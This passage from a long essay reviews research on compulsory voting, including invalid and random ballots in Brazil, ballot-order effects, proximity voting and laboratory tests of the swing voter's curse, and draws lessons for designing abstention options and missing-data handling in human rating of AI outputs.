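Invalid ballots (blank or spoiled) are more common where voting is compulsory. *Compulsory Voting and Voter Turnout in the Low Countries* (Hennau and Ackaert, 2022) puts them at 6% to 9% of the total in Belgium. In the Netherlands, which made voting voluntary in 1970, the invalid share fell from 2.8% in 1967 to 0.7% in 1971.

Most reluctant voters cast valid votes, however. Flanders ended compulsory voting for its local elections in October 2024, and *Abolishing Compulsory Voting* (Hooghe and Stiers, 2025) reports that turnout fell by almost 26 percentage points. The drop roughly measures how many people had been voting only because they had to. At the previous Belgian local elections, in 2018, about 91% of the electorate voted. Even if 9% of those ballots were invalid and reluctant voters cast all of them, those ballots would account for only about 8 of the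 26 points. The voters who make up the other 18 points, about two thirds of the reluctant group, must have chosen a candidate or party.

In Brazil, where the fine is small and voters can excuse an absence afterwards, many reluctant voters stay away. At the 2014 elections, 19.4% of the electorate abstained and another 9.6% cast blank or spoiled ballots, while 47% of voters surveyed said they would not vote if they didn't have to. In *Voter Behavior Under Compulsory Voting*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Brasília, Freire (2020) calculates that about 20% of the electorate must have cast a valid vote unwillingly, even if every absence and every invalid ballot came from reluctant voters.

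Some invalid ballots are mistakes rather than abstentions, and their number depends on how hard the ballot is to fill in. When Brazilian municipalities introduced voting machines in 1998, blank and null votes fell substantially, and valid votes rose most in poorer places. Researchers linked invalid votes in Australia's 1987 and 1990 elections to compulsory voting, the complexity of the voting system and the large number of immigrants. A designer who sees many blank entries on a rating form should likewise check whether raters understood the form before concluding that they were unsure.

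Other invalid ballots are protests. Some Latin American countries stop requiring people to vote once they reach a certain age. In a 2017 study that Freire reviews, Singh compared people on either side of that age and found that compulsion increases invalid voting among those who distrust politics or have a negative view of democracy. Their protest corresponds to the fifth reason for abstaining in the ibuprofen example, an objection to the question itself. More information about the candidates would do little to change their minds.

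### Random votes in Brazil

The reluctant voters who do choose somebody may have a mild preference they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to express, or they may pick anyone. Freire set out to measure how many pick anyone, and later published the study as a journal article with Mathieu Turgeon, the thesis supervisor. A survey firm questioned 8,008 adults online between September 25 and October 6, 2018, just before the first round of Brazil's general elections. The firm used quotas for gender, age, region and social class rather than a random sample, and the participants were slightly better educated and better off than Brazilians as a whole.

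People may be embarrassed to admit that they vote for just anyone, so Freire used a *list experiment*, which lets respondents answer without revealing what they personally do. A randomly chosen control group saw a list of four things people do during elections:

- changing the TV channel to avoid election broadcasts
- wearing a candidate's or party's button or sticker
- watching a televised debate
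- avoiding talk about politics with friends or family

They reported only how many of these things they usually did. Four other groups of about 1,100 people each saw the same list with a fifth item added. This item was to "vote for any candidate whatsoever" for a given office "only because voting is compulsory", and the office was different for each group.

People were assigned to lists at random, so the groups should on average do the first four things equally often, and any difference in the average count comes from the fifth item. If the control group averages 1.8 items and a group with the longer list averages 1.9, then about 10% of people vote for just anyone. A person's own answer stays private unless they do everything on the list or nothing on it, so Freire chose items that would make both rare.

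After the list, the 1,139 people in the control group answered direct questions about random voting. The table shows their answers next to the number of candidates a voter in São Paulo state had to choose from in 2014.

| Office | Candidates in São Paulo, 2014 | Say they vote for anyone because voting is compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| State representative | 1,878 | 13.4% |
| Federal representative | 1,318 | 12.2% |
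| Governor | 9 | 9.6% |
| President | 11 | 8.2% |

Random voting was significantly more common for the two legislative offices than for governor and president. Freire had predicted this because the media give legislative candidates little coverage and voters find it hard to learn about them. The number of candidates probably matters too, although the study did not vary it.

The list experiment also gave estimates of around 10%, and none differed significantly from the direct answers. Freire concludes that Brazilians do not find random voting embarrassing, and relies on the direct answers afterwards. The lack of a significant difference is only limited evidence for this, because list experiments give respondents more privacy but are less precise than direct questions. If individual counts have a standard deviation of about one item, the difference between two groups of 1,100 has a margin of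 error of about 8 percentage points, compared with 2 for a direct question. In a later chapter, Freire cites a finding that list experiments with fewer than 3,000 participants may miss a bias of 10 to 15 points. Some people may well have concealed their random votes, in which case the direct figures are too low.

Interest in politics made the largest difference. Freire's statistical model, which holds traits such as age, income and education constant, predicts that 25.7% of people with no interest at all vote randomly for state representative, compared with 7.1% of the very interested. For president, the gap was 8.7 points. Averaged over the four offices, people without a college degree were 4.3 points more likely to vote randomly than graduates. People who definitely wouldn't vote if it were voluntary were 5.5 points more likely to vote randomly than those who definitely would, but this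 difference was statistically significant only for federal representative.

Political knowledge made no difference. Freire measured it with eight questions on topics such as the candidates' parties and the length of a senator's term, but suspects the questions may not have measured it well. The model also controls for interest and education, which leaves less for knowledge to explain. If the result is sound, a knowledge test would not have identified the random voters. In a rating scheme, they would resemble workers who pass the entry exam and then click through boring items.

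### How much harm these votes could do

If these votes were coin tosses, they would hardly matter in a large election. If 8.2% of a million voters tossed a coin in a two-way presidential race, their 82,000 votes would typically shift the margin by about 290 votes. A candidate who led by 1,000 votes among everyone else would lose only about once in 4,000 such elections. This is hard to reconcile with Freire's view, based on Jakee and Sun's model in *Is Compulsory Voting More Democratic?* (2006), that random votes are very unlikely to cancel out.

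But people who vote for "any candidate whatsoever" do not choose at random. Freire suggests that some copy friends and family, and that others use whatever is at hand, such as a slogan they heard on the radio. Brazilian campaigns scatter small leaflets, called *santinhos*, outside polling stations, hoping that some voters will pick one up and type in the number printed on it. Such votes don't reflect the voters' own views, but they favor the campaign with the most leaflets on the ground. If 55% of the 82,000 careless voters picked the same candidate for a reason like this, that candidate would gain 8,200 votes on the rival.

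The survey cannot show how many of these votes compulsion causes, because it had no comparison group from a country where voting is voluntary. The item named the law as the reason for voting randomly, so the results rely on people's own explanations. Freire argues that this makes the estimate conservative, since people who vote randomly for some other reason had no reason to select the item. That may be so, but the survey still doesn't show how common random voting would be without the law. Freire could have compared Brazilians on either side of age 70, when the obligation to vote ends, but did not. Freire also warns that the figures may not apply elsewhere, since few countries have so many candidates or require voters to type in a number of up to five digits.

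### More embarrassed by a blank than by a guess

The same survey had two more groups, whose fifth item was voting blank or voting null "just because voting is mandatory". Here the list experiment gave higher estimates than the direct questions. Asked directly, 15% admitted to blank votes and 21% to null ones, but the list estimates were 24% and 30%. The gap was much wider among reluctant voters, of whom 25% admitted to blank votes and 34% to null ones, while the list estimates were 47% and 52%.

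These figures are far above the 9.6% of invalid votes in 2014, so they can't be read as shares of ballots. The survey asked what people "usually" do, and Brazilians vote for five offices at a general election, so someone who often leaves one of the five blank might well have counted that. The estimates are also imprecise, and Freire used a looser statistical standard for these gaps than for random votes. Even so, Brazilians seem more reluctant to admit leaving the ballot blank than to admit voting at random.

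Freire suggests that this embarrassment may explain some of the random votes, if people feel they ought to choose somebody even when nobody is watching. That would help explain why voters pick a candidate at random when they could press a button to cast a blank vote. Raters have more reason to guess than voters do, because an employer can see how often each rater presses "unsure". Letting raters abstain without penalty may therefore still leave many guesses in the data if they think abstaining makes them look lazy or ignorant.

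Freire's two analyses also suggest that invalid and random votes come from different kinds of people. Null votes were more common among people who thought corruption was widespread in all parties (29%) than among those who trusted the parties more (17%), and interest in politics made no significant difference. Interest mattered most for random votes. The contrast is tentative, because Freire measured interest differently in the two analyses and the list estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. If the contrast is real, an "unsure" button will mainly attract raters who object to a task, while bored raters will keep guessing.

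### Votes that follow the ballot paper

Ballot papers provide indirect evidence of careless voting, because a voter who doesn't care may choose the first name. Voters rank the candidates in Australian Senate elections, and researchers found that they tended to number them in the order they were listed, which Australians call a donkey vote. Freire cites a 1984 estimate by Jonathan Kelley and Ian McAllister that ballot order affects close to 3% of Australian voters, and attributes this to people who vote only because they have to.

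Ballot order also affects results where voting is voluntary. In the United States, it decided the winner in nearly 5% of local elections for city councils and school boards, and it substantially affected the outcome in 7 of 59 primary races in California. Where ballots carry photographs of the candidates, about 1.5% of voters are swayed by looks, mostly people with little interest in politics. Some people therefore vote carelessly even when the law doesn't make them vote, and we can't tell from the Australian figure how much of the effect would remain if voting there were voluntary.

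Kelley and McAllister's 3% is smaller than any of the Brazilian percentages, but donkey votes all go to the top name on the ballot paper. They may be unrelated to the voters' opinions, yet they are perfectly predictable from the order of the names. If 3% of a million voters cast them, the top candidate gains 30,000 votes on every rival, about a hundred times the typical shift from the 82,000 coin tosses.

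Rotating the names so that each candidate heads an equal share of the ballots can undo most of this harm, because it spreads the careless votes evenly over the candidates. The voters are no better informed, but their shared habit now produces random noise, which is unlikely to change the result in a large electorate. Shuffling the order of two answers does the same for raters who favor the first one they read, and for AI judges with a similar position bias. It doesn't correct a habit tied to the content, such as choosing the longer answer, because changing the order doesn't change the length of the answers.

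### Votes that lean without a printed order

Compelled votes can also favor one side for reasons unrelated to ballot layout. In *Does compulsory voting increase support for leftist policy?*, Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid (2016) found that compulsory voting with a penalty raised support for left-wing positions in Swiss referendums by up to 20 percentage points. Random votes could hardly explain this, because they can only pull a result toward an even split. To raise support from 25% to 45%, for example, 80% of all votes would have to be random. The researchers attribute the increase to poorer citizens, who favor such policies and whom the law brings to the polls. If so, these forced votes contain information about what people want, and it would be a mistake to discard them as noise.

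Votes can also lean one way without any conviction behind them. Wauters and Devroe (2017), in *Forced to vote, but not for women*, found that compulsory voting in Belgium affects how people vote for women. They tested whether this was because reluctant voters have different attitudes to women in politics, or because they know less about politics and so choose in a less sophisticated way. The evidence supported only the second explanation. Someone who saw only the election results might have mistaken the pattern for prejudice.

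### Whether compelled votes match the voter's own views

A lean in the vote totals doesn't show whether individuals voted for the party closest to their views. Political scientists usually check this by asking voters to place themselves on a left-right scale, placing the parties on the same scale, and seeing whether each voter chose the nearest one, which they call *proximity voting*. If a voter puts herself at 4 on a ten-point scale, with one party at 3 and another at 7, a vote for the party at 7 counts as a mismatch.

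A voter may pass over the party closest to her views because she thinks it corrupt or its leader incompetent, so a mismatch is not necessarily a mistake. The result can also depend on who judges where the parties stand. In a 2010 study that Freire describes, Singh used the average of voters' own placements of the parties and found that compulsory voting weakened proximity voting. When he used placements by experts instead, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

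The first evidence that reluctant voters' choices match their preferences less well came from Belgium. Selb and Lachat (2009), in *The more, the better?*, used an election survey to identify people who would probably not vote if they were free to abstain. These people were less interested in politics and knew less about it than willing voters, and their choices were clearly less consistent with their own political preferences. Compulsion mainly affected this consistency, and had less effect on which parties people favored. Selb and Lachat therefore doubt that compulsory voting gives everyone's interests equal representation. Hooghe and Stiers (2017) reached a similar conclusion about Australia and Belgium, where reluctant voters gave less weight to how close a party was to their own position.

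Later research suggests the effect is smaller. In *Compulsory Voting Rules, Reluctant Voters and Ideological Proximity Voting*, Dassonneville, Feitosa and colleagues (2019) studied Australia, Belgium and Brazil, using surveys that asked how likely people would be to vote without a legal obligation. They also studied Switzerland, where the rules differ between cantons. Reluctant voters tended to pay less attention to ideological proximity, but the effect was limited, and statistically significant in only half of the elections. Hennau and Ackaert report that, in this study, the least willing voters were about 10% less likely than the most willing to choose the nearest party. They also cite work by Martin Rosema, who found that even voters with little political sophistication manage a fairly good match.

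A gap of that size is much smaller than random voting would produce. A voter picking blindly among eight parties would choose the nearest one about one time in eight. If willing voters choose the nearest party 60% of the time, a voter who is 10% less likely to do so still chooses it 54% of the time. The effect on the whole electorate is even smaller. The turnout drop in Flanders suggests that reluctant voters cast about 29% of the votes there, so even if each were 10 percentage points less likely to choose the nearest party, the overall rate would fall by only about 3 points.

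Compulsory voting may affect other ways of choosing less. Dassonneville, Hooghe and Miller expected it to weaken both proximity voting and voters' tendency to hold governments responsible for the economy, since both were thought to require political knowledge. They compared up to 113 elections in 44 countries between 1996 and 2015. Proximity voting was weaker where voting was compulsory, but voters held governments responsible for the economy just as much as elsewhere. One possible reason is that people notice a recession without following politics, whereas they have to learn where parties stand. If the same holds for raters, a reluctant one may still see that an answer ignores the question, but fail to notice that it gives the wrong dose of a drug.

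### Why the studies disagree

Singh found that a legal obligation to vote raised turnout, but found no evidence that people who had to vote used different criteria from those who were free not to. The study used a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between invented candidates whose traits, such as party or policy positions, vary at random. Over many choices, this shows how much each trait matters to them. Singh compared the choices of people just below and just above an age at which the obligation begins or ends. These two groups should closely resemble each other, so any difference in how they choose is probably due to the obligation.

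Singh's result and the Belgian one are compatible because the two studies test different things. The share of people who would rather not vote is the same on both sides of the age limit. If the two sides choose alike, becoming obliged to vote has not changed how people decide. Reluctant people on both sides may still choose less carefully than willing ones, and the law still makes more of them vote.

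Survey studies can separate reluctant voters from willing ones by asking questions such as "Would you vote if you didn't have to?", but they cannot isolate the effect of the law. Reluctant voters are also less interested and less informed, and their choices might be no better or worse if voting were voluntary. The causation could also run the other way. A voter whose views are about equally far from two parties has less reason to vote and is more likely to pick the slightly more distant one. That vote would count as a mismatch but make little difference to the voter, much like a rater's mistake on two nearly equal answers.

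Hypothetical answers still have some value. Before Flanders changed its law, surveys and simulations suggested that turnout would probably fall by between 20% and 35%, and it fell by almost 26 points. But the total could be right even if some people misjudged whether they would vote. If they did, the survey studies have mixed willing and reluctant voters, which would make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is.

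| Study | Who is compared | Match with voters' views or criteria | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selb and Lachat | Willing and reluctant voters in Belgium | Clearly weaker among reluctant voters | Reluctant voters choose less consistently |
| Dassonneville, Feitosa and colleagues | Willing and reluctant voters in three countries, and Swiss cantons | Somewhat weaker, significant in half of the elections | The difference is small and does not appear everywhere |
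| Dassonneville, Hooghe and Miller | Countries with and without compulsory voting | Weaker on ideology, unchanged on the economy | Electorates under compulsion rely less on ideology |
| Singh | People just above and below an age limit | No detectable difference in criteria | The obligation does not change how a person chooses |

Comparisons between countries cover whole electorates, so they capture changes both in who votes and in how people choose, but countries with compulsory voting also differ from others in their parties, history and electoral systems. Swiss cantons make a better comparison because they have more in common with one another than countries do, but few have had compulsory voting in recent decades, and by 2014 only Schaffhausen still had it.

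Singh's null result also has limits. Only some of the people obliged to vote do so because of the law, so an effect confined to them would be hard to see in the average. If the obligation brings in 10% of an age group and changes how often those people choose based on policy by 20 percentage points, the group's average moves by only 2 points. The comparison also covers only people near the age limit, and people newly obliged to vote may behave differently after several elections. And since most voters don't know how their country enforces its rules, some may feel obliged when they are not, which would make people on either side of the age limit look more alike.

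The conjoint format also spares people the hardest part of voting, learning about the candidates, by describing both on the screen. Even a person who has never followed politics can compare them. A Brazilian who has to find a state representative among 1,878 names gets no such help. Most rating tasks are closer to the conjoint experiment, because the rater has both answers to read. When the page contains everything needed for the judgment, reluctant raters may judge about as well as willing ones, if they read it. The ibuprofen pair is closer to the Brazilian ballot, because careful reading can't make up for knowing no pharmacology.

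If reluctant raters fell short of willing ones by only about as much as reluctant voters seem to, forcing them to answer would usually help. Suppose 71% of raters are willing and right 70% of the time, and the reluctant 29% are a tenth less likely to be right, or right 63% of the time. Their edge is then 0.26, and the break-even rule from the last section requires only about 0.18. The comparison is loose because each voter's choice is judged against that voter's own views, while raters are judged against an answer that is right for everyone. The calculation also assumes that raters err independently, but votes that follow a leaflet or the ballot order are not independent.

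## Whether voters know when to abstain, and learn when they may not

Letting people abstain improves a verdict only if the people who abstain are mainly those who would otherwise have guessed. Supporters of compulsory voting argue that people who have to vote will learn something first. Economists have tested both ideas in the laboratory, where they control what each voter knows, and political scientists have looked for signs of learning in real elections.

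### The swing voter's curse

In the 1994 Illinois elections, 3,106,566 people voted for governor, but only 2,144,200 voted on a proposed amendment to the state constitution. At least 31% of those who voted for governor left the amendment blank, although they already had the ballot in their hands. Fatigue alone can't explain this, because constitutional proposals come first on the Illinois ballot. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, explain such abstentions by differences in information. In their model, an uninformed voter who wants the same outcome as the informed voters can do better by leaving the decision to them, even when voting takes no time, money or effort.

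Their argument rests on the fact that a vote matters only if it changes the result. Suppose an electorate has to decide whether to adopt a new policy. Everyone wants the policy if it is cheap, and nobody wants it if it is expensive. Uninformed voters think there is a 90% chance that it is expensive. At least one voter knows the truth, but nobody knows how many do.

If uninformed voters follow their beliefs, they all vote against the policy. When the policy is expensive, informed voters oppose it too, so no single vote can change the result. An uninformed vote can change the result only when informed voters back the policy, which they do only when it is cheap. So an uninformed voter who cares about the result should vote for the policy, despite being 90% sure that it is a bad idea. But if all uninformed voters do this, a single vote can change the result only when the policy is expensive,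 so each of them should go back to voting against it.

Uninformed voters can solve the problem by all abstaining, because the informed voters then decide, and they get it right. If one uninformed voter voted anyway, her vote could affect the result only if there were exactly one informed voter, and only by cancelling that person's correct vote. With one informed and one uninformed voter, the result is always right if the uninformed voter abstains. If she votes against the policy instead, the two agree 90% of the time and tie the other 10%. A coin toss gets half of the ties wrong, so the result is right only 95% of the time. Her vote does harm even though it is right 90% of the time, because the informed voter is always right and both votes count the same.

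Real experts make mistakes, so a less accurate rater's vote can still help. Suppose a rater who is right 60% of the time judges an item with one colleague who is right 80% of the time, and a coin toss settles ties. Her vote lowers the chance of a correct verdict from 80% to 70%. If she has two such colleagues, her vote raises it from 80% to 83%, as in the earlier example with the same accuracies. She should therefore abstain in the first case and vote in the second, even though her own accuracy is the same in both.

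*Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) models an electorate whose members range gradually from ignorant to expert. Everyone has at least a hunch and voting takes no effort, yet many abstain to avoid overruling people who know more. Some people with below-average expertise still vote, and turnout is between 50% and 60%. So how sure a rater should be before answering depends on how many others will judge the item and how good they are at it. Raters often don't know these things, but the designer can find out and tell them how sure they need to be.

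The argument for abstaining also assumes that someone else will judge the item. For training pairs that get only one label, this is true only if the platform gives skipped pairs to someone else.

### What uninformed people do when they may abstain

In *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2009) tested the model by randomly making each subject either perfectly informed or completely uninformed. They also varied the number of partisans, who vote for the same option whatever the truth is. Partisans give an uninformed voter a reason to vote. Suppose two partisans always choose A, one voter knows which option is better, and two are uninformed. If the uninformed voters abstain, A always wins, which is right half the time. If both vote for B, they cancel out the partisans, and the informed voter decides correctly every time.

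The subjects behaved much as the model predicts. When the two options were equally likely to be right, uninformed subjects tended to abstain, and as partisan bias grew, they voted to offset it, though not completely. Individuals varied, but turnout and efficiency closely followed the predictions. A rater who knew that some colleagues always choose the longer answer could likewise choose the shorter one whenever she was unsure. That might improve the verdict, but her label would no longer record what she thought of the answers, so the designer would do better to correct for the biased raters directly.

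Other experiments found many more uninformed votes. In *The curse of uninformed voting*, Großer and Seebauer (2013) had 220 students in Cologne vote in groups of three or seven on which of two equally likely colors was correct. Before voting, each student could pay 25 points for a private hint that was right 75% of the time. Everyone in the group earned 200 points if the majority chose correctly. Each student played 30 rounds with the right to abstain and 30 without.

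Students who had bought a hint almost always followed it. Those who hadn't should have abstained when they could, but they voted 39% of the time in groups of three and 40% in groups of seven. More than half the students (119 of 220) did this at least once. Uninformed voting declined somewhat with practice in groups of seven, but not in groups of three. Of the guesses, 54% were for blue and 46% for yellow, although the colors meant nothing.

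Großer and Seebauer suggest that some students didn't realize a random vote could do harm. Others may have been embarrassed to abstain, or may have feared that the rest would stop buying hints if they saw people abstaining. *The Case for Nil Votes*, by Ambrus, Greiner and Sastro, reports an experiment that removed the last two motives. Subjects at the University of New South Wales in Australia voted only once, on paper ballots that nobody could trace to them. Each group had three informed members, whose hints were right 90% of the time, and three uninformed ones. Everyone earned $15 if the group chose correctly and $5 if it didn't, and casting a ballot cost 20 cents.

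If the three uninformed members abstain, a group like this is right 97% of the time. If one of them guesses, that falls to 92%, which costs each member about 54 cents on average, and the guesser also pays the 20 cents. Even so, 55% of uninformed subjects voted for a candidate when they were free to abstain.

The experiment also tested an official *nil vote*, a box on the ballot for choosing neither candidate. In the compulsory groups, anyone who didn't hand in a ballot lost $5, so nearly everyone handed one in. The last column below assumes that guesses are random, with even odds, and that informed members follow their hints.

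| Rule | Uninformed who spoiled the ballot or chose nil | Uninformed who voted for a candidate | Correct results these rates imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, no nil box | 0% | 55% | 91% |
| Voluntary, nil box | 21% | 33% | 93% |
| Compulsory, no nil box | 14% | about 86% | 88% |
| Compulsory, nil box | 39% | about 61% | 91% |

With a nil box, compulsory voting does about as well as voluntary voting without one. The uninformed groups had only 33 to 36 members each, and the drop from 55% to 33% was statistically significant in one test but not in another. Still, the pattern makes sense if people dislike abstaining less when the form presents it as a proper answer. Ambrus and colleagues estimate that 45% of their subjects felt obliged to vote for a candidate whatever the alternatives, and that only 14% had no qualms about abstaining or spoiling a ballot. For rating forms, this suggests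 listing "cannot judge" among the answers instead of relying on raters to leave a blank or look for a skip link, though many raters will probably guess anyway.

### Partial knowledge

Unsure raters usually know something, so it matters whether people abstain more as their evidence gets weaker. Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2014), in *Compulsory versus Voluntary Voting*, tested this with 216 students at the University of Pittsburgh in groups of nine. A computer assigned each group a red jar, in which 90% of the balls were red, or a blue jar, in which 60% were blue. Each student privately drew one ball, and the group then voted on which jar it had. A blue ball was stronger evidence than a red one, because few balls in the red jar were blue. Drawing a blue ball made the blue jar 86% likely, while drawing a red ball made the red jar 69% likely.

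The students seem to have understood the difference, even though they had to infer it. When they were free to abstain, 94% of those with a blue ball voted, but only 71% of those with a red one did. The model predicted 100% and 54%, so people with weak evidence abstained more than others but less than they should have. The instructions never mentioned voting, so civic duty is an unlikely reason for the extra votes. Bhattacharya and colleagues suspect that the students disliked choosing an option labeled "no choice".

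In another version, students who abstained received a random bonus of up to 10 cents, against a dollar for a correct group decision. Voting fell to 41% among those with a red ball, but also to 70% among those with a blue one. A designer who pays raters to abstain is therefore likely to lose some good judgments along with the doubtful ones.

People can also abstain too much. In an experiment by Rebecca Morton and Jean-Robert Tyran, every subject had some information, but experts had better information than the rest. As Ambrus and colleagues describe it, many non-experts abstained even when the experts' advantage was so small that the group would have done best with everyone voting. These subjects could easily see that others knew more, whereas the Pittsburgh students had to work out whose evidence was stronger. A platform that tells ordinary raters that doctors will also judge an item may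 lose useful labels. Some AI judges also abstain on items they could have answered.

These experiments suggest that people have a rough sense of when they know less than others. Free abstention removed about 60% of the guesses in Cologne and somewhat under half in the Australian groups without a nil box. A paid rater has more reason to guess if the platform pays only for labels, and less if it checks the labels. None of the experiments tested whether people can tell when they are mistaken. The experimenters told subjects how reliable the evidence was, whereas a rater who is wrong about a drug interaction may feel sure.

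### Which groups decide better

Bhattacharya and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between the voting rules. Groups were right 85.6% of the time when everyone had to vote, 89.7% when abstaining was free, and 84.4% when it earned a bonus. None of the differences was statistically significant over the whole experiment, which had only four sessions under each rule. In the last ten rounds, free abstention did better than the bonus, but the evidence that it also beat compulsory voting was weak. The model predicted a gap of less than 3 percentage points between free abstention and compulsory voting, which such a small experiment could easily have missed.

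People who can't abstain can change how they vote, which partly explains the small gap. Suppose the other eight members of a group have drawn four red and four blue balls and voted accordingly. Four balls of each color are about 50 times as likely to come from the blue jar as from the red one. A ninth member with a red ball breaks the tie, but her ball favors the red jar by only 2.25 to 1, so she should vote blue, against her own evidence. The model predicts that 15.6% of people with a red ball will do this under compulsory voting. About 10% did, compared with about 5% when they were free to abstain. Their votes may have improved the group's decisions, but as labels they would misreport the color each person drew. This is another reason to let raters abstain when the labels will be used for training and not just for a majority verdict.

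In Großer and Seebauer's experiment, compulsory voting did better because students bought more hints when they had to vote. The last column of the table shows how often groups would have been right if every uninformed voter had abstained.

| Group size | Rule | Students who bought a hint | Correct decisions | Correct without the uninformed votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Voluntary | 35% | 62.0% | 65.4% |
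| 3 | Compulsory | 47% | 68.8% | 72.5% |
| 7 | Voluntary | 27% | 66.0% | 74.4% |
| 7 | Compulsory | 38% | 69.0% | 78.4% |

Compulsory groups made more correct decisions and earned more after paying for their hints, but both differences were statistically significant only in groups of three. All four average rates of correct decisions are below the 75% that a student deciding alone with one hint would have achieved. In groups of seven, the advantage of compulsory voting depended on uninformed voters in the voluntary groups choosing to vote. If they had abstained, the voluntary groups would have been correct 74.4% of the time, compared with the 69.0% that compulsory groups actually achieved.

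### Why an obligation might make people learn

A voter's ignorance does more harm when she is obliged to vote. Suppose one option leads by a single vote and has a 75% chance of being right. If a voter who knows nothing abstains, the chance of a correct result stays at 75%. If she has to guess, half the time her vote adds to the lead, and half the time it creates a tie, which a coin toss decides. The chance of a correct result then falls to 62.5%. Buying a hint is therefore worth more to her when she must vote, because it lets her avoid this harm as well as add information.

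But everyone else has to vote too. If most of them guess, one informed vote is less likely to decide the result, so buying a hint is less worthwhile. In Großer and Seebauer's model, compulsory voting can even lead to an outcome where nobody buys information. This did not happen in the laboratory, although students bought fewer hints as the rounds went on. In groups of three, the effect of compulsion on buying was not significant in the first half of the sessions, when each student had experienced only one of the rules.

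The size of the penalty also matters. Rohde's doctoral dissertation at the University of Mannheim compares fines for abstaining in a theoretical model. In the model, a small fine always leads more people to inform themselves than voluntary voting does. A fine large enough to make everyone vote has that effect only if voting is burdensome enough; otherwise, fewer people inform themselves. The incentive to learn weakens further if uninformed voters lean toward one side. Applied to raters, the model suggests that a heavy penalty for pressing "unsure" could lead fewer of them to inform themselves on short, easy forms, where guessing takes almost no effort.

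Victoria Shineman also compared the two rules in a 2010 laboratory experiment. According to Bhattacharya and colleagues, compulsion strengthened the incentive to cast an informed vote. Shineman's model treats voting as an individual decision, in which people ignore how their choices affect other voters. Voters in this model are much like a rater who works alone and earns more for correct answers.

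### Whether real voters learn

In these experiments, participants' earnings depended on whether the result was correct, and groups had at most nine members. In a national election, a single vote almost never decides the result, nobody rewards voters for being well informed, and voters can comply with a compulsory voting law without learning anything.

In *The Paradox of Compulsory Voting*, Milner, Loewen and Hicks (2007) used money to imitate compulsory voting. They recruited Montreal college students who could vote for the first time in the Quebec election of March 2007. Two groups expected payment for completing one survey before the election and another after it, but one group would be paid only if they also voted. If compulsion makes people learn, this group should have followed the campaign more closely and known more about it. Milner and colleagues conclude that being made to vote did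 not necessarily make the students more attentive or better informed.

The experiment covered a single campaign, so it can't show whether years of compulsory voting would have a larger effect. The campaign was also an unusually close race between three parties, and students in both groups may have heard plenty about it. Shineman later ran a similar field experiment in San Francisco, offering some residents money for voting in a municipal election, and found that they did become better informed. Local elections get less attention, so motivated voters have more to learn.

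Paying people to vote resembles paying raters per label, since both can collect the money without learning anything. The Montreal result suggests that a rater paid this way will give a label without doing any research. The San Francisco result is more hopeful, but whether it applies to raters probably depends on how easily they can find the information they lack.

Voting becomes compulsory at 18 in Brazil, which let Fernanda Leite Lopez de Leon and Renata Rizzi test the effect of compulsion without payments by comparing young people on either side of that age. Their 2012 draft reported that compulsion made people better informed, but the later version of the study found no effect. Since they reached different conclusions from the same natural experiment, any effect is probably small or depends heavily on how they analyze the data.

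Another Brazilian study, by Raphael Bruce and Rafael Costa Lima, found that people watched more television news once they turned 18, but found no corresponding change at 70, when the obligation ends. One explanation is that the obligation helps young people form a habit that outlasts it. If raters are similar, a requirement to answer would help new ones most, and a designer could later relax it without losing much. But watching the news is only a measure of effort, and De Leon and Rizzi's later result suggests that this kind of effort may not add much knowledge. Similarly, a rater who spends longer on a page doesn't necessarily judge it better.

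Jill Sheppard compared countries and found that political knowledge is more evenly spread where the authorities enforce penalties for not voting. This fits the idea that compulsion mainly affects people who would otherwise pay no attention. However, the countries differ in many other ways, and knowledge can be evenly spread and still low. If the same holds for raters, an enforced requirement should narrow the gap between the best and the worst, while an unenforced one should change little. Unlike an election authority, a platform can also check the answers themselves, using gold questions.

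### Requiring the work but not the answer

A rating platform can therefore require raters to study an item and still let them say they can't judge it, whereas compulsory voting combines the obligation to learn with the obligation to choose. In the ibuprofen example, the form could require every rater to open a page on drug interactions and copy out the sentence that mentions blood pressure tablets before it offered A, B and "cannot judge". The rater who knew no pharmacology might then be able to choose. If the page didn't help and that rater selected "cannot judge", the designer would learn that the item needs a pharmacist.

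The possible gain resembles the rise from 69.0% to 78.4% in Großer and Seebauer's compulsory groups of seven when the uninformed votes are left out. An election can't discard those votes, because nobody knows which they are. The 78.4% is probably too optimistic as a forecast, because students might have bought fewer hints if they had known that their guesses wouldn't count. A platform can prevent this by paying raters only if they do the reading, though it then pays for reading time on every item, including those they would have judged correctly without it. The requirement makes most sense for items where a few minutes of reading can settle the question. It would do little for the teacher who found both answers reasonable, since she couldn't learn from any reference page which kind of patient was asking.

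## Who and what goes missing when judging is voluntary

The main argument for compulsory voting is that if people who stay home want different things from people who vote, the result misrepresents the country, however carefully the voters choose. The designer of a feedback system can defend compulsory rating in the same way. Forced judgments may be noisy, but voluntary ones come from only some raters and cover only some items, and the missing raters and items may be different.

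Picture the ratings as a table with a row for each rater and a column for each item. A rater who never takes part leaves an empty row, and an item that everybody skips leaves an empty column. Empty rows do most harm when the designer wants to know what people think, because one person's opinion can't replace another's. Empty columns do most harm when the designer wants to know how good the outputs are. In both cases, the size of the error is:

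error = share missing × (average among those present − average among those missing)

Suppose 30% of a chatbot's users rate its answers, and 70% of those raters prefer short answers, compared with 40% of the users who stay silent. Based on the ratings alone, 70% of all users would seem to prefer short answers, but the true figure is 49%. The error of 21 points is the share of users who stay silent multiplied by the 30-point gap between the two groups (0.7 × 30). Collecting more ratings from the same kinds of users therefore wouldn't reduce it.

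### When a gap does no harm

Missing raters or items cause no error if they resemble the rest. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) uses a classification by the statisticians Roderick Little and Donald Rubin that separates harmless gaps from harmful ones. Let X be all the ratings, including those nobody gave, X_obs the recorded ones, and R the pattern of filled and empty cells.

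Ratings are *missing completely at random* if the pattern has nothing to do with the ratings:

P(R | X) = P(R)

They are *missing at random* if the pattern depends only on what is on record:

P(R | X) = P(R | X_obs)

Ratings can be *not missing at random*, usually because the chance that someone gives a rating depends on what the rating would have been.

| Type of gap | Example | What the designer can do |
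|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | A server fault deletes a tenth of the ratings | Ignore it |
| Missing at random | Raters skip long outputs, and the log records length | Compare outputs of similar length |
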